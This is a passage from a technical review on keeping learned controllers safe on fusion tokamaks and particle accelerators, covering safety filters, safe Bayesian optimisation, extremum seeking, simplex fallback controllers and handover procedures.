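There are two partial remedies. A designer can include the drift in the envelope, so that the filter restricts the shape commands before the coil runs out of current. The projection can also give more weight to the coil that stabilises the plasma. If that is the second coil in the 400 V example, and it has nine times the weight of the first, the filter sends 210 V and 190 V, cutting 90 V from the first coil and 10 V from the second.

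### Computing time

In the fastest hardware test, Wabersich and colleagues limited the two currents of a synchronous electric motor by filtering its two voltages, with a control cycle of 150 µs. They solved the quadratic program in advance for all possible inputs, so the real-time computer only had to look up one of 127 regions and do a short calculation. This took 14.5 to 23.7 µs on average, depending on κ, with a calculated worst case of 28.04 µs. The test command was a step in the requested voltage, not the output of a neural policy. The current never left the safe set, so the experiment did not test whether the filter could bring it back.

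| System | States and commands | Filter time | Control cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor, hardware | 2 and 2 | 28.04 µs at worst | 150 µs |
| Car steering, simulated | 6 and 1 | 5.95 ms | 50 ms |
| Chain of five pendulums, simulated | 10 and 5 | 3.4 ms on average | 100 ms |

At TCV, the control algorithm has 50 µs per cycle, and the motor filter alone would use more than half of that to protect just two currents. The number of regions can grow very quickly with the number of limits, so the lookup method may not work for 19 coils. The pendulum filter would take more than three of HL-3's 1 ms cycles, although a tailored solver could probably run faster than the general-purpose software it used. At PSI, which has 10 seconds between commands, the pendulum filter could run almost 3,000 times before each one.

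The control invariant set is computed offline. For the pendulums, a classical method had not found it after 24 hours, while an approximation with zonotopes, symmetric shapes that are easy to compute with, took about one second. Wabersich and colleagues also trained a neural network to approximate h, which avoids the solver. The guarantee is then weaker, because the machine is only certain to stay near the safe set, at a distance that depends on the network's error.

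### Filters for plasmas and particle beams

A single arXiv query found no experiment with a safety filter around a learned policy on a tokamak, but it could have missed work that describes the method in other words. The tokamak experiments covered here relied on simpler measures, such as the clipping and penalties that Wu and colleagues used on HL-3. For accelerators, Anzalone's survey found no method with a formal guarantee, though a dedicated search could still find one.

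The closest work on plasma comes from simulation. *Burn and Density Control in Uncertain Tokamak Models with Prescribed Error Bounds* (Berger, 2026) presents a controller for the stored energy and density of a burning plasma, which is a plasma kept hot by fusion reactions. The controller adjusts heating power and fuelling, neither of which can be negative. It uses funnel control, a method that needs no detailed model. Funnel control sets a permitted error for each quantity at each moment and reacts more strongly as the error approaches that limit. The paper's proof covers sudden bursts of energy loss and a confinement time that differs from its predicted value.

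When the actuators cannot deliver what the controller requests, the method shifts the target, and the guaranteed error bound applies to the shifted target. For example, if the density target is 85% of the density limit and the permitted error is a tenth of the target, the density is guaranteed to stay below 93.5% of the limit only while the target stays where the operator set it. Berger proves the result assuming that the shifts remain within fixed bounds, and gives conditions under which they do. The demonstration is a simulated ITER benchmark whose model has five state variables and averages over the whole plasma, so it includes no coils or vertical instability.

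Berger suggests that a funnel controller, though not itself a filter, could protect a learned policy by taking over when the error nears its bound. The energy confinement time in the ITER model is about 3.5 seconds, which would leave far more time for computation than shape control does.

Engineers can also check commands before the shot. *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (2024) uses a learned policy to design a library of ramp-down schedules for SPARC, a tokamak under construction in Massachusetts. The policy takes the limits as an input, so operators can generate schedules for different conditions and check each one offline. This is easier than verifying a network that reacts in real time. The policy also worked in a more detailed simulator than the one it trained in. But a fixed schedule does not respond to disturbances during the shot, so the controllers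 that follow it still need their own protection.

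## Searching for better accelerator settings without tripping the beam

Simulations of beam loss in a large accelerator are rarely accurate enough to supply the model that a safety filter needs, so the model has to be built from measurements on the machine. Each new measurement sends beam through a setting whose losses are unknown in advance. Accelerator groups have worked on this problem with optimisation algorithms, which search for one good magnet setting rather than training a policy.

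### What a trip hides

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues tested several of these algorithms at HIPA, a chain of proton accelerators at PSI in which Injector 2 feeds a larger ring cyclotron (*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, 2022). HIPA delivers up to 1.4 MW of beam power with around 90% availability, according to *Beam Intercepting Devices* (2026).

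If a loss signal at HIPA crosses its limit, the protection system stops the beam. In the 2022 tests, it did so before the control system had registered the reading that triggered the stop. The optimiser then has a setting to avoid but no reading to fit its model to. It cannot distinguish a signal 1% over its limit from one at three times its limit, although the two require backing off by very different amounts.

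Safe optimisation requires every setting tried during the search to respect the hardware limits, with high probability, whereas in many constrained optimisation methods only the final setting has to respect them.

### How the safe set grows

Safe Bayesian optimisation fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This statistical model gives an expected value and a standard deviation for every untried setting. The standard deviation is small near measured settings and grows with distance from them, at a rate determined by a parameter called the lengthscale.

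Kirschner and colleagues used one Gaussian process for the objective and one for each signal that could stop the beam. They scaled each signal as

g(x) = (signal − limit) / limit

where x is the vector of magnet settings. A value of −1 means no signal at all, and 0 means that the signal is at its limit. The search then runs as follows:

1. Measure at a setting that operators know to be safe.
2. Update all the Gaussian processes.
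3. For every constraint, compute an upper confidence bound, the expected value plus some multiple of the standard deviation. The safe set contains the settings where every bound is at or below −0.1, which leaves a margin of 10%.
4. Find the most promising setting in the safe set, counting uncertainty in its favour. If a more promising one lies outside, consider the safe setting closest to it as well. Try that one if its constraints are more uncertain than the objective at the safe favourite, because measuring there may widen the safe set.
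5. Apply the chosen setting, wait for the machine to settle, measure, and return to step 2.

The table shows how far the safe set reaches after one measurement, assuming one constraint and no noise. The calculation uses the HIPA group's type of Gaussian process, with an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before any data, and a bound one standard deviation above the expected value. Distances are fractions of the range over which a magnet may move.

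| First reading | Lengthscale 0.1 | Lengthscale 0.2 | Lengthscale 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| −0.2 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

The group used a lengthscale of 0.2 and let each magnet's current vary by ±2 A, so a distance of 0.10 is 0.4 A. If the algorithm measures −0.7 at that distance, the edge of the safe set moves out to about 0.18. With many constraints, the signal closest to its limit usually determines how far the search can go.

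The lengthscale is an assumption about how smoothly the machine's signal varies. At 0.5, the algorithm may jump a quarter of the range after one reading of −0.8, and if the real signal climbs to its limit within a fifth of the range, the jump trips the beam. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites safety violations from such misjudged model settings. It also describes a variant that assumes only a cap on how steeply the signal can change, so users must estimate that cap instead of the lengthscale. At PSI, the software plotted the predicted safe region during the search so that operators could spot an implausible model.

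The confidence bound is also less strict than the theory requires. In a Gaussian model, the true value at any one setting is more than one standard deviation above its expected value 16% of the time. Most of the caution probably comes from the other choices. The model treats every setting as unsafe before it has any data, and the group used a signal's warning limit, where one existed, instead of the limit that stops the beam.

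The safe set can grow only outward from its starting point, so the search cannot reach a better setting on the far side of a band of high losses. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that the set must expand after a finite number of measurements, unless no expansion is possible at the required accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore defines the goal as the best setting within the largest region that the search can reach safely.

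### Searching along lines

A grid with only ten values for each of 16 magnets has 10¹⁶ points, too many to check at every step. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) replaced the full search with a sequence of searches along lines, and applied it to SwissFEL, PSI's X-ray laser, with up to 40 parameters.

In the 2022 version, each round starts with two measurements per magnet in a small ball around the best setting so far. These give a new best estimate, and the algorithm then takes ten measurements along the line from the old best through the new one. A round with 16 magnets therefore takes 42 measurements. At each step on the line, the algorithm checks 300 candidate settings against 224 constraints, which requires 67,200 confidence bounds. The whole computation took about 1.5 seconds on one processor core.

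Kirschner and colleagues also limited the step size, because HIPA's feedback loops need time to settle after a large change. In the step-limited variants, each new setting lies within a distance of 0.1 of the current best estimate, which allows each of the 16 magnets 0.1 A if they all move equally. A variant without this limit took about 1.5 times as long to finish, although it could cross the safe region in one move.

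### The 2022 tests at HIPA

The objective was a weighted sum of readings from about 60 beam loss monitors. The weights account for the lower activation caused by low-energy losses and for the uneven spacing of the monitors. The constraints covered 224 signals that could stop the beam, mostly collimator currents and temperatures and loss monitor readings. The algorithms adjusted quadrupoles, magnets that focus the beam, in the 870 keV line leading to Injector 2.

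The group ran the first tests at 100 µA, starting from deliberately detuned settings. For comparison, it also ran the line search without constraints and two standard optimisers that ignore limits. Nelder–Mead moves a small cluster of trial points downhill, and CMA-ES samples a cloud of settings and shifts it towards the better ones.

| Beam and magnets | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100 µA, 5 magnets | Nelder–Mead | Over a constraint limit at steps 2 to 4, beam trip at step 12 |
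| | Line search without constraints | Beam trip at step 19 |
| | CMA-ES | Over a constraint limit at step 12, no trip, final loss about 0.1 |
| | Safe line searches | No trip, final loss about 0.1 |
| About 1,930 µA, 16 magnets | CMA-ES | Beam trip, ended after 50 steps |
| | Safe line search, one magnet at a time | Beam trip, ended after 110 steps |
| | Safe line search, estimated best direction | Two complete runs, no trip |

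At low current, CMA-ES reached the same final loss as the safe methods, so the constraints affected the search but not the final loss. At full current, the machine started close to its optimum and had less to gain. Kirschner and colleagues write that the step-limited safe search matched or beat the losses reached by both CMA-ES and human operators.

The abstract describes tuning up to 16 parameters subject to 224 constraints, but no single test combined 16 parameters with 224 separately modelled constraints. For the 16-magnet runs, the group used an earlier configuration that modelled only the maximum of the 224 signals and had no safety margin. The maximum has a kink wherever one signal overtakes another, and a smooth Gaussian process fits kinks badly. The group suspects that either this poor fit or noise on a signal close to its limit caused the trip in the safe search. The group tested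 the version with 224 separate models and a safety margin on five magnets, at a twentieth of the production current. Two trip-free runs at full current are too few to estimate a trip rate.

Another test at SwissFEL combined readings from 16 loss monitors into one constraint and recorded no losses. In this test, the step limit mainly kept the laser's pulse energy steady during the search, so users could continue their experiments.

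### Safe extremum seeking

Extremum seeking needs no statistical model. The algorithm adds a small sine wave to each magnet's setting, with a different frequency for each magnet. For each magnet, it multiplies the measured objective by that magnet's sine wave and averages the product, which isolates the part of the signal that varies with that magnet. The average estimates the slope of the objective, and the algorithm changes the setting in the direction that lowers the objective.

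Williams, Scheinker and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Safe Extremum Seeking for Accelerators*, estimated the slope of a barrier function h in the same way. Apart from the sine waves and a speed factor, the settings θ follow

dθ/dt = −∇J + A∇h, with A = max(0, ∇J·∇h − ch) / |∇h|²

where J is the cost to minimise, ∇ denotes the slopes with respect to each magnet, and c determines how fast the settings may approach the limit. This is the projection from the previous section combined with the barrier condition, except that the slopes are estimates.

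In an example with two magnets, ∇J = (−2, 0), ∇h = (−1, 1) and c = 1. Raising the first magnet's setting lowers J but also reduces the headroom h.

| Headroom h | Correction A∇h | Resulting motion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | (2, 0) |
| 0.5 | (−0.75, 0.75) | (1.25, 0.75) |
| 0 | (−1, 1) | (1, 1), along the limit |

Because the slopes are estimates, the guarantee is weaker than for a barrier with a known model. Williams and colleagues call it practical safety, meaning that h may fall slightly below zero, but the designer can reduce the violation by using smaller sine waves and slower steps. They advise setting the limit with a margin, for instance at 0.6 for a signal that must not fall below 0.5, and keeping a higher-level controller that shuts the machine down.

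The method was tested at LANSCE, a linear accelerator about a kilometre long at Los Alamos, on three steering magnets in the section where the beam has an energy of only 750 keV. The algorithm had to increase the downstream current while keeping the current lost on a collimator below about 0.5 mA. Operators first found a good setting by hand and then detuned the magnets, which put the collimator current over its limit. The algorithm brought the downstream current back to 1.8 mA and the collimator current to about 0.5 mA.

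Safe Bayesian optimisation needs a safe starting point, whereas this method recovered from an unsafe one. But the test was a single run that began outside the limit and ended at its edge. It shows that the method can return to the limit, but gives much less evidence that the method stays within the limit while searching.

In a simulation with six magnets, the group compared the method with ordinary extremum seeking with a beam-loss penalty in its objective. One penalty weight gave similar safety and performance, but finding it would have taken many trials or extra knowledge of the machine. Every tested value of c kept the beam approximately within the limit, and c affected only the speed of approach.

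### Live tuning since 2024

More recent tests on running machines have mostly relied on simpler protection. Kato and Mitsuka (2025), in *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization*, tuned the injection of beam into SuperKEKB, an electron–positron collider in Japan, on 12 days in November and December 2024. Their tool modelled the injection efficiency but none of the signals that could abort the beam. It searched a small range around the current settings, then moved that range to the best point found. It broke each change into steps of at most 0.0015 mm or mrad. The size of the range was based on operators' experience that the beam isn't suddenly lost that close to a stable setting.

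The tool triggered no beam aborts in 12 days, which is still compatible with an abort on up to 22% of days if the days were independent and alike. The improvement exceeded normal fluctuations on six of those days. On one of the six, the injection efficiency for positrons rose from 54.5% to 68.4%, which allowed the highest positron current the collider had reached. The tool adjusted only three parameters.

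*Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (2026) made the search smaller at ISAC, a rare-isotope accelerator in Canada, by using a physics model to set the focusing magnets and Bayesian optimisation only for the steering. This took up to four to six times fewer steps than a fully Bayesian search. If the beam trips, the system automatically inserts a Faraday cup near the source to catch the beam.

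Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (2026). Bayesian optimisation chose the first 50 settings of each run, and extremum seeking chose the remaining 150. The algorithms adjusted seven amplitudes and phases of the accelerating fields to reduce the summed reading of 88 loss monitors. Hard limits restricted each step to 0.02% in amplitude and 0.05 degrees in phase, within narrow overall ranges.

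The group made six runs, each with different data for the initial model. All six ended with losses about 25% lower, while the transmitted current mostly stayed within 2% of its starting value. The routes differed, as the highest loss reading in the Bayesian phase shows:

| Data behind the initial model | Highest loss, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Simulation, or one week of history | 1.05 to 1.06 |
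| One month of history | 1.13 to 1.17 |
| Three months of history | 1.23 |

Readings fluctuate by about 4%, so the recent data caused no clear increase. The older data, however, sent the search in the wrong direction at first. Each row is based on one to three runs. Leon and colleagues also had no model of the limits, and they state that real-world use would need more attention to safety.

### What a neural controller could use

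A learned policy could use the Gaussian processes as the model in a safety filter. Handling HIPA's 224 constraints took 1.5 seconds, which would fit within Injector 2's 10-second cycle. But computing time limits a Gaussian process to roughly 1,000 to 2,000 measurements, and a policy training at one step every 10 seconds produces that many in three to six hours. The filter would then have to discard data or use an approximation.

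The safe set could also define where a policy may explore when training begins. On Injector 2, the reinforcement-learning group found such boundaries through manual scans. Growing a safe set would instead establish them step by step and widen them as the data allow, but it would take extra beam time before training.

The 2022 results also provide a benchmark for policies trained on a live beam. Nelder–Mead tripped HIPA within 12 steps, and operators on Injector 2 triggered up to seven interlocks in one change of configuration, so a policy that trips the beam twice in a day of training is not necessarily doing badly. A fair comparison would count trips per hundred new settings, at the same beam current and with the same limits.

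These methods produce a setting rather than a rule for reacting, so none of them replaces a policy. If the beam changes, they have to search again, and one search at SuperKEKB took 27 to 40 minutes. Haj Tahar and colleagues chose reinforcement learning for Injector 2 partly because the accelerator's response to the same correction varies with the number of turns and the state of the resonators. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends the growing safe set to systems that move between states, and requires that the controller can get back from each state it visits. It assumes a finite list of states, whereas the inputs of the Injector 2 policy are continuous.

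Drift also weakens the guarantees. A standard Gaussian process gives last week's reading the same weight as one from a minute ago, yet the best injection settings at SuperKEKB change within hours. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) accounts for change over time, so a reading guarantees the safety of fewer settings as it ages. Suppose a signal that must stay below 0 reads −0.8 and may drift by 0.05 per hour. With a margin of 0.1, that reading guarantees the safety of its own setting for 14 hours and of neighbouring settings for less. The designer still has to know the fastest possible drift. Extremum seeking follows a drifting machine without needing that rate, but the safety theorem of Williams and colleagues assumes that the cost and the limit depend only on the settings, not on time.

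## Handing control to a network and taking it back

A safety filter changes individual commands but leaves the network in control. If the network fails outright, or the plasma reaches states not covered in training, another controller has to take over. The usual design for this is the simplex architecture, which goes back to *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), a report from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

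### The simplex architecture

Engineers first used simplex to replace software on a running machine. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a safe way to do this with control programs. *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi) extends the argument to commercial components, some of which will inevitably contain bugs.

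The architecture has three parts, which *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) names as follows:

1. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved that it keeps the machine safe.
2. The baseline controller is verified to keep the machine safe, usually at some cost in performance.
3. The decision module monitors the machine and switches between the two.

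On a tokamak, a PID controller could be the baseline, or fallback, and a learned policy would be the advanced controller. The safety proof covers only the fallback and the switching rule, so, as with a safety filter, a group can retrain the network without repeating the proof. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation builds on a later paper by Sha, writes that the combined system "retains the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second".

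### The recoverable region

The proof depends on switching to the baseline controller while the system is still in the recoverable region. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues define this region as the states from which the baseline controller guarantees recovery. The recoverable region is usually smaller than the controllable region described earlier for the vertical instability, because it depends on the gains, delays and sensors of one particular baseline controller.

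The decision module cannot wait until the plasma reaches the edge of this region, because the network may push it over the edge before the fallback's first command takes effect. A safe rule therefore assumes the worst command that the power supplies allow. Take the earlier model of vertical drift, dx/dt = γx − bu, and suppose that the fallback can recover any drift up to X = bU/γ, where U is the highest voltage. If the network pushes the wrong way at full voltage for a time D, the drift stays below X only if it started below

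X · (2e^(−γD) − 1)

At a growth rate of 1,400 per second and with D equal to one TCV cycle of 0.1 ms, the decision module has to switch to the fallback at 74% of X. If D reaches 0.5 ms, this threshold falls to zero, so the fallback could not guarantee recovery even for a plasma exactly on target. At a growth rate of 150 per second, the threshold reaches zero when D is 4.6 ms.

Such a rule often takes control from a network that was operating safely. *Real time reachability for verified simplex design* presents a method that reduces these unnecessary switches by computing, while the machine runs, which states it could reach. For an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, the method could verify a region more than twice as large as an earlier method could, and it also ran on small embedded processors. Like an elongated plasma, an inverted pendulum is unstable and has limited actuators, but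 it has far fewer state variables.

### Smooth transfer

Two controllers rarely request the same voltages for the same plasma. If the control system switches between them in a single cycle, the voltages jump and disturb the plasma. Smooth transfer, which control engineers call bumpless transfer, avoids the jump. One method blends the two commands:

u = (1 − w)·u_old + w·u_new

where w rises from 0 to 1 during the transition. If the network requests 300 V and the PID controller 100 V, the coil receives 200 V halfway through.

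Another method sets the PID controller's integral term so that the controller's first command equals the last command sent before the switch. Suppose the last command was 200 V and the proportional and derivative terms add up to 50 V. If the software sets the integral term to 150 V, the voltage stays at 200 V.

A PID controller on standby without this correction can wind up, because it keeps summing an error that its own commands cannot reduce. On HL-3, Wu and colleagues found that the network held the plasma's position at a persistent offset from its target. If that offset were 0.5 cm and the sum grew by 10 V per millisecond for each centimetre, as in the earlier example, the standby command would grow by 2,000 V over 400 ms. Wu and colleagues blended the commands, but they do not describe how they set the PID controller's sum before it took over again.

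### Handover on TCV

On TCV, a conventional controller forms the plasma and holds its position and current. At 0.0872 s, a time fixed before the shot, control of all 19 coils switches to the network. The plasma still has low elongation then, which makes it comparatively easy to control.

The fixed time also suits the training. Degrave and colleagues started every simulated episode from an equilibrium reconstructed from an earlier shot at the handover time. For the experiment with two separate plasmas in the vessel, called droplets, they changed this starting state and varied the initial currents in the ohmic coils. This training does not include taking over in the middle of a shot.

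In the basic test, the network held the plasma current at 110 kA, raised it to 150 kA, stretched the plasma from an elongation of 1.24 to 1.44, shifted it by 10 cm and formed an X-point. It then brought the plasma back to its condition at handover and lowered the current to 70 kA for the shutdown, without control returning to the conventional controller.

### Handover on HL-3

HL-3 is the only one of the three tokamaks whose published procedure includes a return to conventional control. Wu and colleagues trained their network on the period from 1500 to 2000 ms of a reference shot. In the experiments, they shared shots with other groups that used auxiliary heating, so they delayed the handover to 1600 ms to keep the end of the heating from disturbing the test. At both ends of the network's window, they blended its commands with the PID controller's, using a weight that rose linearly.

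| | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Shots under network control | 3 | 3 |
| Length of the window | 100 ms | 100, 260 and 400 ms |
| Length of each blend | 10 ms | 30 ms |
| After the window | Frequent disruptions | No disruptions |

The network was identical in both campaigns. The second campaign, which had the better outcome, used longer blends and also had more mature fast vertical position control, which was still under development on HL-3 during the first. Wu and colleagues blame the early disruptions on the limited ability of the PID and vertical controllers to suppress voltage variations after control returned to them. Because the blends and the vertical control changed at once, the experiments cannot separate their effects.

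The longest window, in shot 12781, ran from 1600 to 2000 ms. The handover caused a brief fluctuation in the plasma current, which the network corrected.

In shot 12777, the group left out the blend at the end and instead froze all voltages at their last values for 30 ms after the window. The plasma's current and shape began to oscillate. Holding the last command is the simplest response to a failed network, but this test shows that it does not work for long on such a plasma.

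### Handover on DIII-D

On DIII-D, the network overwrites the output of the standard shape controller late in a shot, which leaves the earlier part free for other experiments. The 20 kHz vertical loop can keep running, in which case the plasma control system adds the loop's commands to the network's.

Subbotin and colleagues removed this support in stages. In shot 201381, they left the vertical loop on. In shot 201382, when the network had control for 3 s, they switched the loop off 3 s into the shot. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues report in *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning* that this was one second after the handover, so the network took over at about 2 s and stabilised the plasma alone for about two seconds. Control quality did not change when the loop was switched off.

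The order of these tests makes sense because the fast loop, while it runs, corrects vertical drift in every cycle without first having to detect a network failure. But it protects only against errors in vertical position.

### Scheduled return and triggered fallback

Operators choose the time of a scheduled return before the shot. A triggered fallback happens when a monitored signal indicates a problem. The handovers on all three machines were scheduled, and so were the returns on HL-3.

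| Machine | Network takes over | Network's control ends | Automatic trigger for a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV | At a preset time | With the shutdown | None described |
| HL-3 | At a preset time, with a blend | At a preset time, with a blend back to PID | None described |
| DIII-D | Late in the shot | With the shot | None described |

These papers may leave out routine protection that the machines had anyway. On EAST, for example, the protection system automatically ended a shot after a coil exceeded its current limit under a learned policy, instead of handing the plasma to another controller.

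A successful scheduled return of control is also weak evidence that a triggered one would succeed. On HL-3, the PID controller took over a plasma that a working network had kept under control. A triggered fallback would take over after something had already gone wrong, possibly while the network was still making the problem worse.

A trigger can monitor the machine, the network or both. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous* (2025) describes such a monitor, which switches to a simpler controller to recover from potentially unsafe states. The design was tested on a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm and on a small rover.

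For a future fusion power plant, Subbotin and colleagues suggest a trigger based on the range of plasma conditions in which the network should work, as defined by the random variation in its training. The plant could treat anything outside that range as a failure and activate its protection. Their results show that the boundary would be hard to draw. A network trained on a low-confinement plasma with only short bursts of 2 MW heating also controlled a high-confinement plasma under continuous 7.5 MW heating. Its errors were larger, and a strict trigger might have taken over from it even though it was still controlling the plasma. A trigger that monitored only the plasma's centre would have missed the problem in shot 201382, where the centre stayed on target while the outer boundary moved towards the wall.

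### How much time a fallback has

A displacement that grows at 1,400 per second, the rate on TCV's most elongated plasmas, increases tenfold in

ln(10) / 1,400 = 1.6 ms

which is 16 control cycles at 10 kHz, between six and seven at 4 kHz, and fewer than two at 1 kHz. Within that time, the control system has to detect the problem, decide to switch, transfer control and wait for the power supplies to respond. The table uses illustrative delays for a 10 kHz controller.

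| Step | Duration | Time elapsed | Growth of the drift so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three readings in a row above the threshold | 0.3 ms | 0.3 ms | 1.5 times |
| Decision and first fallback command | 0.1 ms | 0.4 ms | 1.8 times |
| Blend over five cycles | 0.5 ms | 0.9 ms | 3.5 times |
| Delay of the power supply | 0.5 ms | 1.4 ms | 7.1 times |

Only two cycles remain. The table slightly overstates the lost time because it counts the whole blend, during which the fallback already has some influence. In the earlier example, full voltage could recover a drift of up to 5.4 mm at this growth rate, so the trigger would have to fire at about 0.75 mm. Degrave and colleagues put the typical accuracy of TCV's reconstructed plasma boundary at 1 cm. The trigger would therefore have to use the plasma's change in position or its speed, which magnetic probes can measure more finely than its absolute position.

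The trigger waits for three readings in a row because one that fired on a single reading would rarely let the network run. If the threshold is three standard deviations of the measurement noise, a healthy plasma exceeds it in 0.27% of readings, or 27 times per second at 10 kHz. Requiring three in a row reduces false alarms to about one every 5,000 seconds, provided the noise is independent from one cycle to the next. At 1 kHz, however, three readings take 3 ms, during which the drift would grow 67-fold.

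The time budget also assumes that the drift grows by itself. If the network drives the plasma the wrong way at full voltage, all the steps must together take less than 0.5 ms, and the assumed power supply delay alone takes that long. No fallback with these delays can guarantee recovery from such a fault. Limiting the network's voltages would help, because the network would push the plasma less strongly while the fallback could still use the full voltage range to correct it.

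The length of the blend matters as much as the delays. The next table gives the largest drift the fallback can recover if it requests full voltage from the start of a linear blend, assuming no other delays.

| Length of blend | 150 per second, network sends zero | 150 per second, network pushes the wrong way | 1,400 per second, network sends zero | 1,400 per second, network pushes the wrong way |
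|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 cm | 5 cm | 5.4 mm | 5.4 mm |
| 1 ms | 4.6 cm | 4.3 cm | 2.9 mm | 0.4 mm |
| 10 ms | 2.6 cm | 0.2 cm | 0.4 mm | No recovery |
| 30 ms | 1.1 cm | No recovery | 0.1 mm | No recovery |

Blends like those on HL-3 are reasonable for a scheduled return, when both controllers are working and the plasma is near its target. In a triggered fallback, the sudden voltage jump from an immediate switch is usually less harmful than the delay of a blend. A control system could use both methods.

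*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems with Simplex* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing designs for simplex backup controllers because they set no real-time limit for correcting a potentially unsafe course. If a plasma is vertically unstable, the backup controller must regain control before the plasma touches the wall.

### A plasma that the fallback cannot hold

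Researchers use learned policies partly to create unusual plasma shapes, which a conventional fallback is least likely to handle. The PID controller on HL-3 controls only the plasma's current and position, whereas the network also controls its width, elongation and triangularity (how far the cross-section resembles a letter D). During the 400 ms window, the elongation rose from 1.30 to 1.38 and the upper triangularity fell from 0.32 to 0.18, so the PID controller took back a plasma with a different shape from the one it had handed over. It kept the plasma from disrupting, but the shape had changed only modestly.

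The droplets on TCV are a harder case because a fallback designed for one plasma could not simply take over two. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably stabilise the droplets, but only with newly programmed coil currents, new real-time estimators and newly tuned gains.

Arguably, instead of holding the shape the network was holding, the fallback controller only has to bring the plasma to a rounder shape and a lower current and then shut it down. On TCV, the network did this itself at the end of the basic test, but after a triggered fallback the conventional controller would have to do it from whatever state the plasma was in.

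Engineers can use a simulator to check whether the fallback can recover the plasma from states along the network's planned trajectory. For a one-second TCV shot, a test every 10 ms gives 100 starting points. If each test covers 100 ms of plasma, and a control step takes about two seconds to compute, as in the training runs described earlier, the scan takes about 56 hours on one simulator or about half an hour on 100 in parallel. This is much less computing time than training takes, yet none of the three groups reports such a scan. Where the fallback fails, the operators can avoid that plasma shape or accept a disruption on a machine that tolerates it, as TCV does.

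The recoverable region can also shrink during a shot. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the system's dynamics, so that a fallback designed for the intact machine no longer works. On a tokamak, an example would be a coil losing its power supply. Their architecture adds a monitor and a more robust fallback, but a robust controller usually performs somewhat worse, and no controller can replace the force of a missing coil.

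### The cost of a second controller

A full conventional shape controller needs a real-time reconstruction of the plasma's boundary and gains tuned for each shape. Learned policies could make both unnecessary, but a full conventional fallback would require them again. The fallback might also be too slow, because Subbotin and colleagues report that existing reconstruction codes take 1 to 2 ms per step, which could use up the entire 1.6 ms available.

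A fallback that controls only position and current takes much less computation and engineering work. DIII-D's 20 kHz loop estimates the vertical position from a weighted sum of magnetic probe signals and needs no reconstruction. It also needs little computation compared with TCV's policy network, which has 266,280 parameters. The machines already have a conventional controller, because the learned policies take over only once a plasma exists. That controller's gains may suit only the early, round plasma, in which case it would need retuning for the shapes in which a fallback might be needed.

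Besides its own sensors, the fallback needs protected computing time, because a network that overruns its time slot could delay a fallback on the same computer. To prevent this, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* isolates parts of the system from each other, with reserved memory bandwidth and separate sections of the processor's cache.

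### Switching back and forth

Two controllers that are each stable can make a machine unstable if the control system keeps switching between them. Here is a standard kind of example, with two deviations x and y:

Controller A: dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −y − 100x

Controller B: dx/dt = −x + 100y, dy/dt = −y − 10x

Under either controller alone, the oscillation shrinks by 18% per cycle. But controller A converts a deviation in x into a larger one in y, and controller B converts a deviation in y into a larger one in x. If the system uses A until x reaches zero, then B until y reaches zero, and keeps alternating this way, the oscillation grows about threefold every quarter cycle.

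A minimum time between switches prevents this. In the example, a switch can enlarge the oscillation by at most a factor of √10, and either controller removes that growth in 1.15 seconds, or about six turns. Another remedy, hysteresis, uses separate thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. The fallback might take over at a drift of 0.75 mm and return control only after the drift has stayed below 0.2 mm for some time.

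The safest rule for a short shot is to switch to the fallback controller once and leave it in control until the end. This suits policies like those on TCV particularly well, because they trained only from the handover state and might respond badly if they regained control halfway through a shot. The drawback is that one false alarm ends the network's part of the experiment.

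## Supervisors and exception handling in tokamak control systems

Off-normal events are faults or plasma conditions that call for a change of plan during a shot, such as a failed heating source or a density close to the point of disruption. The supervisor responds by selecting a new plan, which may mean replacing a neural network with a fallback controller, adding heating, cutting the gas supply or ending the shot early.

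### One cycle of a supervisor

In *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control*, Vu, Felici and colleagues (2020) describe SAMONE, a supervisory system for TCV. Each control cycle goes as follows:

1. Reconstruction codes turn TCV's sensor signals into general quantities, such as the plasma's pressure and the heating power available.
2. An event monitor sorts these quantities into discrete states, for example a small, medium or large instability.
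3. The supervisor gives each event a danger level (none, low, medium, high or extreme) and derives a reaction level from it, between 0 and 4.
4. A table converts the reaction levels of all events into one control scenario, which is a list of tasks in order of priority.
5. An actuator manager divides the available actuators among the tasks by solving an optimisation problem. The inputs are the priorities, the available resources and the controllers' requests.
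6. The controllers compute commands within their share and send a new request for the next cycle.

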